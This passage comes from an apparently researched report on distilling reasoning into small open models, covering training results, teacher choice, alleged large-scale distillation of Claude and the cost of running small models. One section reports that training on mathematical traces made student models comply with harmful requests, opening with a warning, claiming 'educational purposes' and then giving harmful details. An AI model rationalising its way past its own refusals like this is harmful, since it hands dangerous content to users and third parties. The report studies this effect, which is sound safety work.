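Scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. By step 20, the average answer on GPQA Diamond had grown from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300, so many answers probably hit the 32,768-token limit. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 9,000. Stopping training after one pass would have shown small gains in coding and science but worse instruction following. Ren and colleagues argue that some earlier reports of poor generalisation came from stopping too soon.

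Repeating a small set of examples helped more than training once on a larger set. With the number and size of updates held equal, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000.

The content of the demonstrations mattered just as much. The next table shows single runs of the same student, each using about 20,000 training examples. MMLU-Pro tests reasoning that needs broad knowledge.

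| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, traces and final solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same final solutions without traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions to the same problems, mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, with traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

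Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. It involves no geometry and very little number theory, yet training on it raised the AIME score by 27 points. Ren and colleagues conclude that the student learned general procedures from the traces, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. The student may also have learned the simpler habit of working at length before answering.

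Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a common form of reinforcement learning, using the same problems and the same number of updates. Fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. The researchers don't claim that it is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning depends heavily on how the rewards are designed.

The slogan is therefore too broad, but these results don't overturn the card-game finding. Ren and colleagues tested models on new subjects, whereas Chu and colleagues changed a rule within a familiar task, so a student model trained on long traces could improve at coding and still count a queen as 10 after the rule changes.

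### Reasoning improved while safety got worse

Ren and colleagues also tested three student models on 300 harmful requests. All three complied substantially more often after training on mathematical traces. Training on the same solutions without traces had a much smaller effect, so the mathematics itself was probably not the main cause.

The original models often gave short refusals. The trained models tended to begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details. A search for such phrases found this pattern in 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 31.0% after training without traces, and 67.3% after training with them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the trained model learns to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own refusals.

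The phrase counts are a rough measure, since a longer trace has more room for such phrases. The students also lacked the post-training that teaches released models to refuse, so the size of the effect may differ in released models. Still, a developer should test for harmful answers even after training a model only on mathematics.

In 2023, by contrast, Gudibande and colleagues found that student models trained on ChatGPT's answers became less toxic, because they also imitated its refusals. Mathematical traces contain no refusals, so student models can't learn to refuse from them.

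### How much of the gain is format?

A student model can improve a great deal just by learning how to set out an answer. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten worked solutions per test, then repeated the experiment with damaged versions of those solutions. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Training examples | Average score |
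|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| Correct step-by-step solutions | 64.0% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Solutions with disrupted steps | 52.4% |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Solutions to different problems | 46.7% |
| Final answers only | 8.3% |

Ten examples can't teach much mathematics, so they must mainly have brought out ability the student already had. This also explains an apparent conflict with Li, Cao and colleagues' finding that shuffling the steps removed the whole gain. Their student could already set out an answer after post-training, so it had less to learn from a damaged example.

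Yang and colleagues found that using more than ten examples from each source, even 2,500, brought no consistent benefit, and they concluded that adding data mostly reinforces the format. That conclusion probably holds only for short solutions like theirs. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, short solutions barely changed the AIME score, while long traces for the same problems more than quadrupled it.

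### Fine-tuning can remove reasoning

Companies often fine-tune a reasoning model on their own questions and answers, which rarely include reasoning traces. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate traces. Two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing usable traces on chemistry questions. Their chemistry accuracy still rose to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have missed the loss of traces.

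The damage spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote a complete trace 60% of the time after the chemistry training. It solved 98% of the problems where it wrote a complete trace and 80% of all problems, which implies about 53% on those without one ((0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40). The problems without a complete trace may have been harder, but the model evidently could still reason well and had begun to skip the reasoning.

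The habit comes from the loss function. Some training formats include an empty trace, and each such example makes the model more likely to close a trace as soon as it opens it. Twist and colleagues left the empty trace's tokens out of the loss, which preserved most of Qwen3-8B's traces on mathematics and code. With this change, the model's best chemistry score was 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when they added traces written by GPT-5-mini, a closed model.

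But adding a teacher's traces didn't always work. Olmo-3-7B, trained on the same GPT-5-mini traces, completed its own traces on only 22% of the GSM8K problems. Each test used 256 questions, so small differences between methods mean little, but the differences here are large.

### What a small model can't learn

A small model has limited room for facts. Ten trillion tokens of pre-training text take up about 40 terabytes, at roughly four characters per token. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, 2,500 times less than the text, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 5.6 terabytes, only about seven times less. No method can compress text 2,500-fold without losing most of the detail, so the small model loses many facts, probably the rare ones first.

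Fine-tuning does little to fill these gaps. Gudibande and colleagues warn that training a student to state facts it hasn't stored may teach it to guess. The 12.6-point gain on MMLU-Pro from purely mathematical demonstrations suggests that traces can still help a student use the knowledge it has stored.

Small student models also learn less from long, difficult traces. LIMO's 800 examples barely improved a 3-billion-parameter model, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student in Ren and colleagues' study improved little or got worse on every test. On one problem, that student found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

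Ren and colleagues looked for what this student had missed by comparing its token probabilities on 11 long training traces with those of the 14-billion-parameter student. Some of the largest gaps were at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The small student could follow a calculation fairly well but was worse at predicting when the teacher would change course. Yu and colleagues reported that weak students may do better with shorter solutions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, small models learned less from ten long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 than from ten concise ones by a 7-billion-parameter teacher.

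Pre-training matters as well as size. After training on the same mathematical traces, Qwen3-8B scored 47.7% on AIME 2024, while the older but larger InternLM2.5-20B scored 16.7%.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this dependence. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on reasoning traces, and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. On hard puzzles, the rewards led the models to choose correct moves that they had almost never chosen after fine-tuning, but also reinforced some wrong ones. How well a model predicted human moves after pre-training largely determined how well it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. A developer whose student model fails to learn from long traces may therefore gain more by switching to a better pre-trained model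 than by adding demonstrations or rewards.

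## Must the teacher be a closed frontier model?

The teacher doesn't have to be a closed model, at least for mathematics, where students trained on traces from open models do about as well as those trained on traces from closed ones. A closed teacher probably helps most with problems that open models can't yet solve. Nobody outside the companies involved knows how much the training of the leading open models relied on closed ones.

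### The case for closed teachers

A teacher that never solves a problem can't supply a demonstration for it, and closed models solve some problems that open models don't. For example, open models failed in nearly every attempt at the planning puzzles of Ge and colleagues. A developer who wanted demonstrations for those puzzles would need a closed model, a person or a purpose-built program.

In *ReasonBridge*, Zhong and Tang (2025) used a closed teacher much as s1 did. They had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking solve 58,426 problems, dropped those that either of two Qwen2.5 models could solve, and selected 1,000 traces from a range of subjects. They then trained five open models by adding new parameters, about 0.3% of the total. Qwen2.5-14B-Coder rose from 30.0% to 41.7% on AIME 2024, and reached 46.7% when software inserted prompts such as "Let me double-check my work" into its reasoning. Claude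 3.5 Sonnet scored 40.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, the trained model scored ten points below Claude even with the inserted prompts.

Some of these figures look doubtful. Zhong and Tang report that their models always picked the most probable token, which normally means a single run per test. A score of 41.7% on 30 problems would mean 12.5 correct answers, so it must be an average of several runs or a mistake. They also give Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, a starting score of 78.6% on MATH500, close to the 79.4% that Ye and colleagues measured for the newer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. More importantly, they trained no student on an open teacher's traces, so the experiment can't show that the teacher had to be closed. Zhong and Tang list the dependence on closed models as a limitation.

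In *The Distillation Game* (May 2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues trained the open model Llama-3.2-3B on solutions from three closed models. The providers of those models show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the student learned from summaries. In a separate experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained the same student on full traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table allows a rough comparison of the student's scores on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and on MATH, the harder collection from which MATH500 comes.

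| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Answers without reasoning | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (closed) | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 54.8% | 14.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (open) | about 57% | 15.2% |

The jump on GSM8K from 3.4% to more than 50% is evidence that training on written reasoning helps, whatever its source. A student trained on traces can work through several calculations one by one instead of having to produce the result all at once, as it would if trained on bare answers. Learning the answer format can't explain the jump, because students learn that from bare answers too. On MATH, the closed models' traces added at most five points over answers alone.

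The small open teacher did at least as well as the closed models on GSM8K and about as well on MATH, even though the researchers cut off its traces at 1,024 tokens. The closed models' full traces might have worked better than their summaries, but developers can't normally get the full traces, so the practical comparison is with the summaries.

### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

LIMO's three teachers were all open. More direct evidence comes from s1, whose score on AIME 2025 nearly doubled when the team replaced Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's for the same questions. DeepSeek-R1 was also better at mathematics than Gemini, which may explain the improvement.

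The strongest model is not always the best teacher, though. Guha and colleagues found this with the models they tried for OpenThoughts, and they chose the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B over the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and of Olmo 3, a fully open model from Ai2, both had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, unexpected model often worked best.

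In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) tested how much a teacher's strength matters by giving copies of one student, Qwen3.5-9B, different teachers. Each teacher scored the student's own attempts token by token. One teacher was a copy of the student that Ma had already improved with reinforcement learning, and the other two were stronger open models from the same family. The table shows average scores out of 100 on 172 competitive programming problems.

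| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.10 |
| The student's improved copy | 14.65 | 13.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion parameters) | 34.99 | 3.24 |

The two stronger teachers halved the student's score. Ma's explanation is that a good teacher finds the student's reasoning unsurprising. The measure is the average log probability that the teacher gives to the tokens *x*₁ … *x*_L of an attempt by the untrained student:

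closeness = (1/*L*) Σ log *T*(*x*_t | problem, earlier tokens)

Ma noticed this pattern in the programming results and used it to predict, correctly, which of two teachers would work better in mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that started at 47.4% reached 55.2% when taught by an improved copy of itself and 48.2% when taught by a stronger 32-billion-parameter model.

Closeness may not fully explain why one teacher works better than another. In both subjects, the better teacher was a later version of the student, and the mathematics teacher had already been trained on the problems used for distillation. Ma hasn't yet tested whether an equally close but unrelated model would teach as well. Ma also cites a study by Acikgoz and colleagues, which found two students for which the closest teacher, by a similar measure, was not the best.

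The method is also of little use on its own. Making the improved copy took about 1,243 GPU hours, and the copy is the same size as the student and scores slightly higher, so a developer who has it could use it instead of the student. The method makes more sense for combining several specialised copies into one model, which is how some large developers use on-policy distillation.

Strong teachers also gave disappointing results when they wrote demonstrations. Fine-tuning the same student on solutions from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next left its average almost unchanged at 6.88, although its average best-of-five score rose from 15.12 to 20.20. Fine-tuning on solutions from Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, reduced the average to 0.33. That run made only one pass through the examples, and Ren and colleagues found that scores can fall early in training and then recover. Still, a developer can't assume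 that a better model will write better demonstrations for a given student.

### Why a correct trace can be hard to learn from

Suppose two teachers solve the puzzle about Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan. One writes in plain English that if Ada were in seat 3, the seats left for Cleo and Dan would not be next to each other. The other makes the same deduction in logical symbols that the student has rarely seen. If the student gives each English token a probability of 0.6 and each symbol a probability of 0.1, its loss per token is 0.51 on the English version and 2.30 on the symbolic one. Training makes the largest corrections where the loss is highest, so much of the training on the second teacher's solution goes into learning the notation.

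A teacher can also skip steps. "Rules 1 to 3 put Ada in seat 2" is correct, but a student that needs four sentences to work this out will only learn from that line to write "2" in similar places, not how to make the deduction. Stronger models can do more in a single step, so their traces may be more likely to have such gaps.

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, proposed a quick test for choosing a teacher by how familiar its wording is to the student. They asked each candidate to restate the same problems in up to 100 tokens, then measured the untrained student's average loss on the restatements. To check the test, they trained the student on solutions from each teacher to the same 1,000 questions. The higher the loss on a teacher's restatements, the worse the student did after training.

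The researchers used the test to choose QwQ-32B as the teacher from models small enough to run on their own graphics cards. A student model trained on 5,000 of its mathematics solutions matched OpenThinker-7B, which the OpenThoughts team had trained on 89,000 examples. Careful selection of the problems also contributed, so the choice of teacher doesn't fully explain why the student needed fewer examples.

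This test works with closed teachers because it uses only the teacher's text and the student's probabilities. Ma's measure, by contrast, requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed providers mostly withhold. A developer could therefore include Claude or GPT among the candidate teachers and find out at little expense whether their wording suits the student.

Familiarity can't be the only criterion, because the text most familiar to a student is its own, from which it can learn little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that a teacher must also have abilities the student lacks. The best teacher can probably solve somewhat harder problems than the student and explain them in steps and words the student could almost have produced itself. Frontier models, open or closed, may be too far ahead of a small student to fit that description.

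A teacher that differs greatly from the student can also give sound reasoning a lower score because the phrasing is unfamiliar. In Ma's programming runs with the two stronger teachers, the typical length of the student's reasoning fell from about 57,000 tokens to between 1,400 and 3,800. Ma suspected that these teachers were quicker to end their reasoning and that the student had copied this. But when Ma used that idea to predict changes in length, only one of four predictions was right, so the cause remains unclear.

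### Long and short traces from two open teachers

Open teachers differ greatly in how much they write. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They collected both models' solutions to 300,000 mathematics problems and kept the 242,000 problems that both had solved. DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500.

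They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, Mistral-Nemo and Nemotron-Nano, on each set. The table shows the share of problems each student solved at least once in eight attempts and its average answer length in tokens.

| Student and test | Solved, gpt-oss traces | Solved, DeepSeek-R1 traces | Length, gpt-oss traces | Length, DeepSeek-R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12,951 | 29,328 |
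| Mistral-Nemo, GSM8K | 96.4% | 97.2% | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral-Nemo, MATH500 | 88.8% | 88.0% | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-Nano, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron-Nano, GSM8K | 97.0% | 97.7% | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron-Nano, MATH500 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 1,350 | 5,931 |

Students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces were about as accurate as those trained on gpt-oss's, but they wrote two to six times as many tokens. Since the cost of running a model depends largely on how many tokens it writes, gpt-oss looks like the better teacher for a student that will answer many questions.

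The largest difference in accuracy, on AIME 2025, is only two problems. Shmidman and colleagues also limited every answer to 32,768 tokens. After training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, Mistral-Nemo averaged 29,328 tokens on AIME 2025, so it must often have reached the limit before finishing.

Two other features of the experiment make the comparison less certain. A problem counted as solved if one of eight attempts succeeded, which hides differences in reliability that matter to users, who normally ask only once. Both training runs also used about 11.5 billion tokens, or roughly 13 passes through gpt-oss's shorter solutions and three through DeepSeek-R1's. Extra passes helped in Ren and colleagues' experiments, so they may have helped the model trained on gpt-oss's solutions here. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that longer traces are always better, on which LIMO's selection formula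 was partly based.

### How much have open models taken from closed ones?

An open teacher may itself have learned from a closed one. If so, a developer who uses only open models still depends on closed models indirectly.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of large-scale distillation, saying they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude (Anthropic, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Reuters reported that Anthropic had sent two US senators a letter making a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

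Anthropic returned to the subject in its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The new figure for Alibaba was more than five times the earlier one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for five campaigns at nearly 200 million exchanges.

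| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | February |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | February |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | June |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | September |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and that it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Moonshot's alleged targets included coding, data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce traces even though Claude's own were hidden. It also allegedly had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, so that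 the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

These allegations matter for small models because Alibaba makes Qwen, and most of the students and several of the teachers in recent experiments are Qwen models. The alleged 2026 campaigns came too late to affect Qwen2.5 or QwQ-32B. They came before Qwen4, but no public evidence shows whether Alibaba used any of Claude's answers to train it. DeepSeek-R1's independence from closed models is also disputed, because OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using reasoning traces from OpenAI's models.

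### Estimates of the effect

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their effect on a model. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in Interconnects in February, Lambert estimated how much text they contain. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, the 16.4 million exchanges from Moonshot and MiniMax combined come to roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped to develop, had about 20 billion. Lambert concluded that the data could meaningfully improve the two companies' post-training, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

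The estimate depends on the assumed length of an exchange, which Anthropic hasn't published. At 2,000 tokens each, the total would be only 33 billion. Developers also use many of the tokens they buy to clean or grade other data, so a student may learn from far fewer. But the September figure for Alibaba, 151 million exchanges, is nine times the combined total Lambert used. Under the estimate's original assumptions, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, an amount more typical of pre-training than of fine-tuning.

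Lambert nevertheless doubts that distillation is crucial to the success of Chinese models. Lambert thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field and has no demonstrations of its own. One example is research-level physics, where US models are far ahead on the CritPt test. A developer could collect suitable problems, buy solutions from a frontier model and use them for a first round of fine-tuning. But that is only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and applying reinforcement learning.

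The teacher's demonstrations contribute less to a model's final performance as reinforcement learning contributes more. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the student's own attempts, which another model can't supply. Lambert adds that the strongest models are often poor teachers, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

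Interconnects also gives Chinese developers' limited access to advanced chips as a reason for using closed models, since buying answers from a closed model lets them use someone else's chips. They might get demonstrations that are nearly as good from an open model, but they lack the hardware to generate as many.

Others think the effect is large. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". According to the letter to the senators, distillation helps China approach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner. Just Security, an American publication on law and national security, wrote that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Lambert says the technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks distillation now also happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important.

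Lambert replies to Thompson that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders and that their grading is unreliable. Experiments on small models support Thompson more than this reply suggests. Hong and colleagues' grading criteria and Zhu and colleagues' hints both substantially raised student models' scores during reinforcement learning. These students had only 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, so a model with trillions may gain much less. But the results show that a teacher can still help after reinforcement learning starts, even if it supplies only text.

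Anthropic's claim of a large effect is harder to assess, because the company has published evidence of access but not of improvement. It also has a commercial interest and uses the claim to argue for export controls on chips. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank that favours stronger protection for US models, describes the counts as providers' allegations that nobody has independently verified. It also accepts that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

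Anthropic hasn't published the exchanges, their average length or the logs that link them to each company. The accused companies haven't published their full training data, so outsiders can't tell how many of Claude's answers the companies used, in which models, or at what stage of training.

### Matched training runs

The way to settle the question is to train the same model with and without closed-model data. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on new problems after all training, including reinforcement learning. A developer would train three copies and compare:

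- *A*(none), with no teacher's data
- *A*(open), with solutions from an open teacher
- *A*(closed), with solutions from a closed teacher to the same problems

The difference *A*(closed) − *A*(none) is the total benefit of distilling the closed model. The difference *A*(closed) − *A*(open) is the part of that benefit the developer couldn't have got from an open model. Much of the public argument conflates the two. If an open teacher would have done almost as well, a developer could have copied a great deal from Claude without its model's performance depending much on that choice of teacher.

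The teachers would need to solve the same problems and supply similar amounts of text, or the comparison would partly measure the effect of text length. The open teacher should also have public training data, because if it had learned from Claude, the comparison would understate the closed model's contribution. The developer should repeat each run several times. The tests should cover at least one established field and one new one, since Lambert expects the benefit to differ between them. Measuring accuracy before and after reinforcement learning would show whether an early lead lasts.

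Small versions of this experiment are affordable. Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 examples took seven GPU hours, and switching its teacher from Gemini to DeepSeek-R1 has already produced two of the three copies for mathematics, though without reinforcement learning. But a small student's results might not apply to a model with trillions of parameters, and only a few companies can afford to train a model that large three times.

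## When is a small open model cheaper?

A small open model is cheaper when it makes few more errors than the closed model it replaces and the customer has enough queries to recover the cost of training it. At late 2026 prices, replacing the leading closed model can pay off after tens of thousands of queries. Replacing a cheap closed model takes millions of queries to pay off, unless the small model is also more accurate.

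### The break-even volume

Training a small model has a fixed cost, *F*, which covers the problems, the teacher's tokens, checking, training, evaluation and upkeep. After that, each query costs *c* to run. If the model answers correctly with probability *p* and each error costs the customer *L*, the average cost of a query is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

The saving per query from replacing a closed model with an open one is therefore

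*s* = (*c*_closed − *c*_open) − (*p*_closed − *p*_open)*L*

and the customer breaks even after *F*/*s* queries. If *s* is zero or negative, that never happens.

As an invented example, suppose *F* is $5,000, a query costs $0.05 on the closed model and $0.005 on the open one, and the closed model is right 95% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the open model's accuracy and the cost of an error.

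| Open model's accuracy | Cost of an error | Saving per query | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | $0 | 4.5 cents | 111,000 queries |
| 93% | $1 | 2.5 cents | 200,000 queries |
| 93% | $3 | −1.5 cents | never |
| 97% | $3 | 10.5 cents | 48,000 queries |

The open model costs a tenth as much to run in every row, but if it is two points less accurate, it becomes more expensive overall once an error costs more than $2.25. Errors in real work often cost more than that. If a clerk on $30 an hour needs ten minutes to find and fix a mistake, the mistake costs $5.

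Customers also rarely know the accuracy gap precisely. If each model's accuracy comes from a separate test of 500 questions, a measured gap of two points has a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to +5 points. If each error costs $1, the true break-even volume could be 92,000 queries, or the customer might never break even. Spending more on evaluation raises *F* but may prevent an expensive mistake.

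### Prices in late 2026

The next table uses late November prices from Anthropic's product pages for *Claude Fable 5.2*, the leading closed model, and *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a cheap one. The example query has 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, including any reasoning.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 21.6 cents |
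| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.27 cents |

Hosted small open models have no single price, because any company with the hardware can offer them, but assuming a price of zero gives the lowest possible break-even volume. With *F* at $5,000 and equal accuracy, a customer would need at least 23,000 queries to recover the cost of replacing Fable 5.2 and 1.9 million for Haiku 5.5. If the open model instead cost half as much as Haiku, the figure for Fable would barely change and the figure for Haiku would rise to 3.7 million.

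Haiku 5.5 is so cheap that accuracy matters far more than price. Replacing it with a small open model saves at most 0.27 cents per query. If an error costs $1, that saving disappears once the open model is 0.27 percentage points less accurate. If training instead makes the open model four points more accurate than Haiku, the customer avoids four cents of errors per query and breaks even after 125,000 queries, even if both models cost the same to run. So the main reason to train a small model for a task that Haiku can attempt is to do the task better.

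Discounts and surcharges change these figures. Anthropic halves Haiku's price for work submitted in batches, but charges five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens. At the higher rate, a query with 150,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 8.75 cents, so a free open model could recover $5,000 after about 57,000 such queries. Customers who process long documents therefore have more to gain from a small open model, if the model can handle the length.

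A customer can also fine-tune some small closed models. *Distillation with Programmatic Data Curation*, by Jesson, Bianconi and colleagues, compares several small models fine-tuned on successful answers from larger OpenAI models. It measures cost per success, which is the cost of a task divided by the success rate. The table shows how many times cheaper two of the fine-tuned models were than GPT-4.1.

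| Task | Qwen3-8B (open) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names from text | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| Navigating a simple text game | 4.6 | 29.4 |
| Finding articles to verify a claim | 9.1 | 23.1 |
| Airline customer service | 1.8 | 10.4 |
| Retail customer service | 4.0 | 15.2 |

The small open model was cheaper than the large closed one on every task, but three of the five small closed models were even cheaper on every task. These models are now old. The researchers' company, TensorZero, makes software for this kind of fine-tuning. Their measure counts only the price of another attempt as the cost of a failure. This is reasonable if a verifier catches the failure, but not if a wrong answer reaches a customer.

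### What training costs

The lowest published training costs leave out most of the work. Shen and colleagues put the cost of generating data and training an early version of SERA, their software-repair model, at $2,000 for 40 GPU days, or $50 per GPU day. The table applies that rate to other training runs. The results are rough because the researchers used different hardware.

| Training run | GPU hours | Cost at $50 per GPU day | Main costs left out |
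|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 1,000 examples | 7 | $15 | Gemini's 59,029 solutions, filtering, marking |
| SAT-RL, logic puzzles | about 190 | $400 | writing templates for 16 kinds of problem |
| SERA, early version | 960 | $2,000 | staff, earlier experiments |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation | 1,800 | $3,750 | training the teacher, the earlier distillation |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 17,920 | $37,000 | the earlier distillation |

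The s1 figure is the most misleading. The teacher model for s1 generated about 210 million tokens of reasoning, which would cost $105 with Haiku 5.5 or $8,400 with Fable 5.2 at today's output prices.

SERA's $2,000 includes the teacher model's work, but it probably doesn't cover the full cost of the published model. Shen and colleagues say that $2,000 was enough to beat earlier models with public code and data, and they put the budget for matching Devstral-Small-2 at $9,000. The published SERA scores 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.0% for Devstral-Small-2 under the same conditions. Training a student model for a single software project cost $1,300.

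They also published the cost of training on different numbers of demonstrations. Their teacher was an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, which they could run on their own hardware or use through its developer's paid service.

| Demonstrations | Own hardware | Paid service | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | $75 | $37 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | $138 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | $679 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | $1,469 | 46.6% |

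The first $75 raised the score nine points from the untrained model's 24.4%, and the next $2,900 added 13 more points. A customer who can accept a modest score can therefore keep *F* very low. The paid service also halved the total bill, so a large teacher isn't necessarily cheaper to run when you own its weights.

Shen and colleagues estimate that their method, SERA, reaches a given score at one fifty-seventh of the cost of an earlier method, SWE-smith. Only a factor of about three comes from the price of each demonstration, which was about $0.52 for SWE-smith and $0.187 for SERA. The rest comes from their estimate, based on a fitted curve, that SERA needs fewer demonstrations.

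Staff can easily cost more than computing. SERA's team had one researcher, two engineers, two advisors and 32 GPUs. Running all 32 at $50 a day each would cost $1,600 a day, so experiments left out of the final bill could soon cost more than the bill itself. Reinforcement learning needs more people, because someone has to build isolated environments in which the student can safely run code. Shen and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning for coding agents takes at least 12 researchers and 64 GPUs, plus months of engineering.

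Adding one engineer for one month, at a hypothetical cost of $15,000, raises *F* in the first example from $5,000 to $20,000. If each error costs $1, the break-even volume rises from 200,000 to 800,000 queries. Upkeep adds further cost, since a model trained on last year's tax rules or an old version of a program needs new demonstrations and another evaluation. The developer can reuse the old demonstrations that are still correct to train a newer student.

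### Prompting can take fewer tokens than training

In their Syntropy experiment on communication protocols, Li and colleagues compared prompting two frontier models, one closed and one open, with fine-tuning a small model and then using it. Prompting took fewer tokens and less time.

| | Tokens | Time | Protocols covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, prompting | 0.5 million | 59 minutes | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompting | 0.5 million | 41 minutes | 4% |
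| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, training | 4.2 million | 20 minutes | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, generating refinements | 27.5 million | 17 hours | 100% |

Training used a small share of the open model's tokens. Most went into generating refinements, partly because of Syntropy's checks during generation. Without those checks, generation took 8.6 million tokens, but far more of the refinements failed the final check.

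The larger models also wrote fewer refinements for each protocol they covered. GPT-5.5 wrote about eight, while the fine-tuned models averaged between 19 and 35. GPT-5.5 used about 28,000 tokens per protocol covered, compared with 317,000 for the small model, including the tokens used to train it.

But a token from a 7-billion-parameter model costs much less than one from a frontier model. Half a million tokens would cost $20 at Fable 5.2's output price, or $1.11 for each of the 18 protocols covered. Running the small model for 17.7 hours on one GPU at $50 a day would cost about $37, or 37 cents for each of 100 protocols. The small model could be cheaper per protocol despite using 11 times as many tokens. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues warn that running times varied with the GPUs available, and a better prompt might have increased GPT-5.5's coverage at little cost.

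### Idle hardware and long traces

A company that rents a GPU pays for it whether or not queries arrive. If the GPU produces *r* tokens per second at full load and is busy for a share *u* of the time, then at $50 a day a million tokens cost

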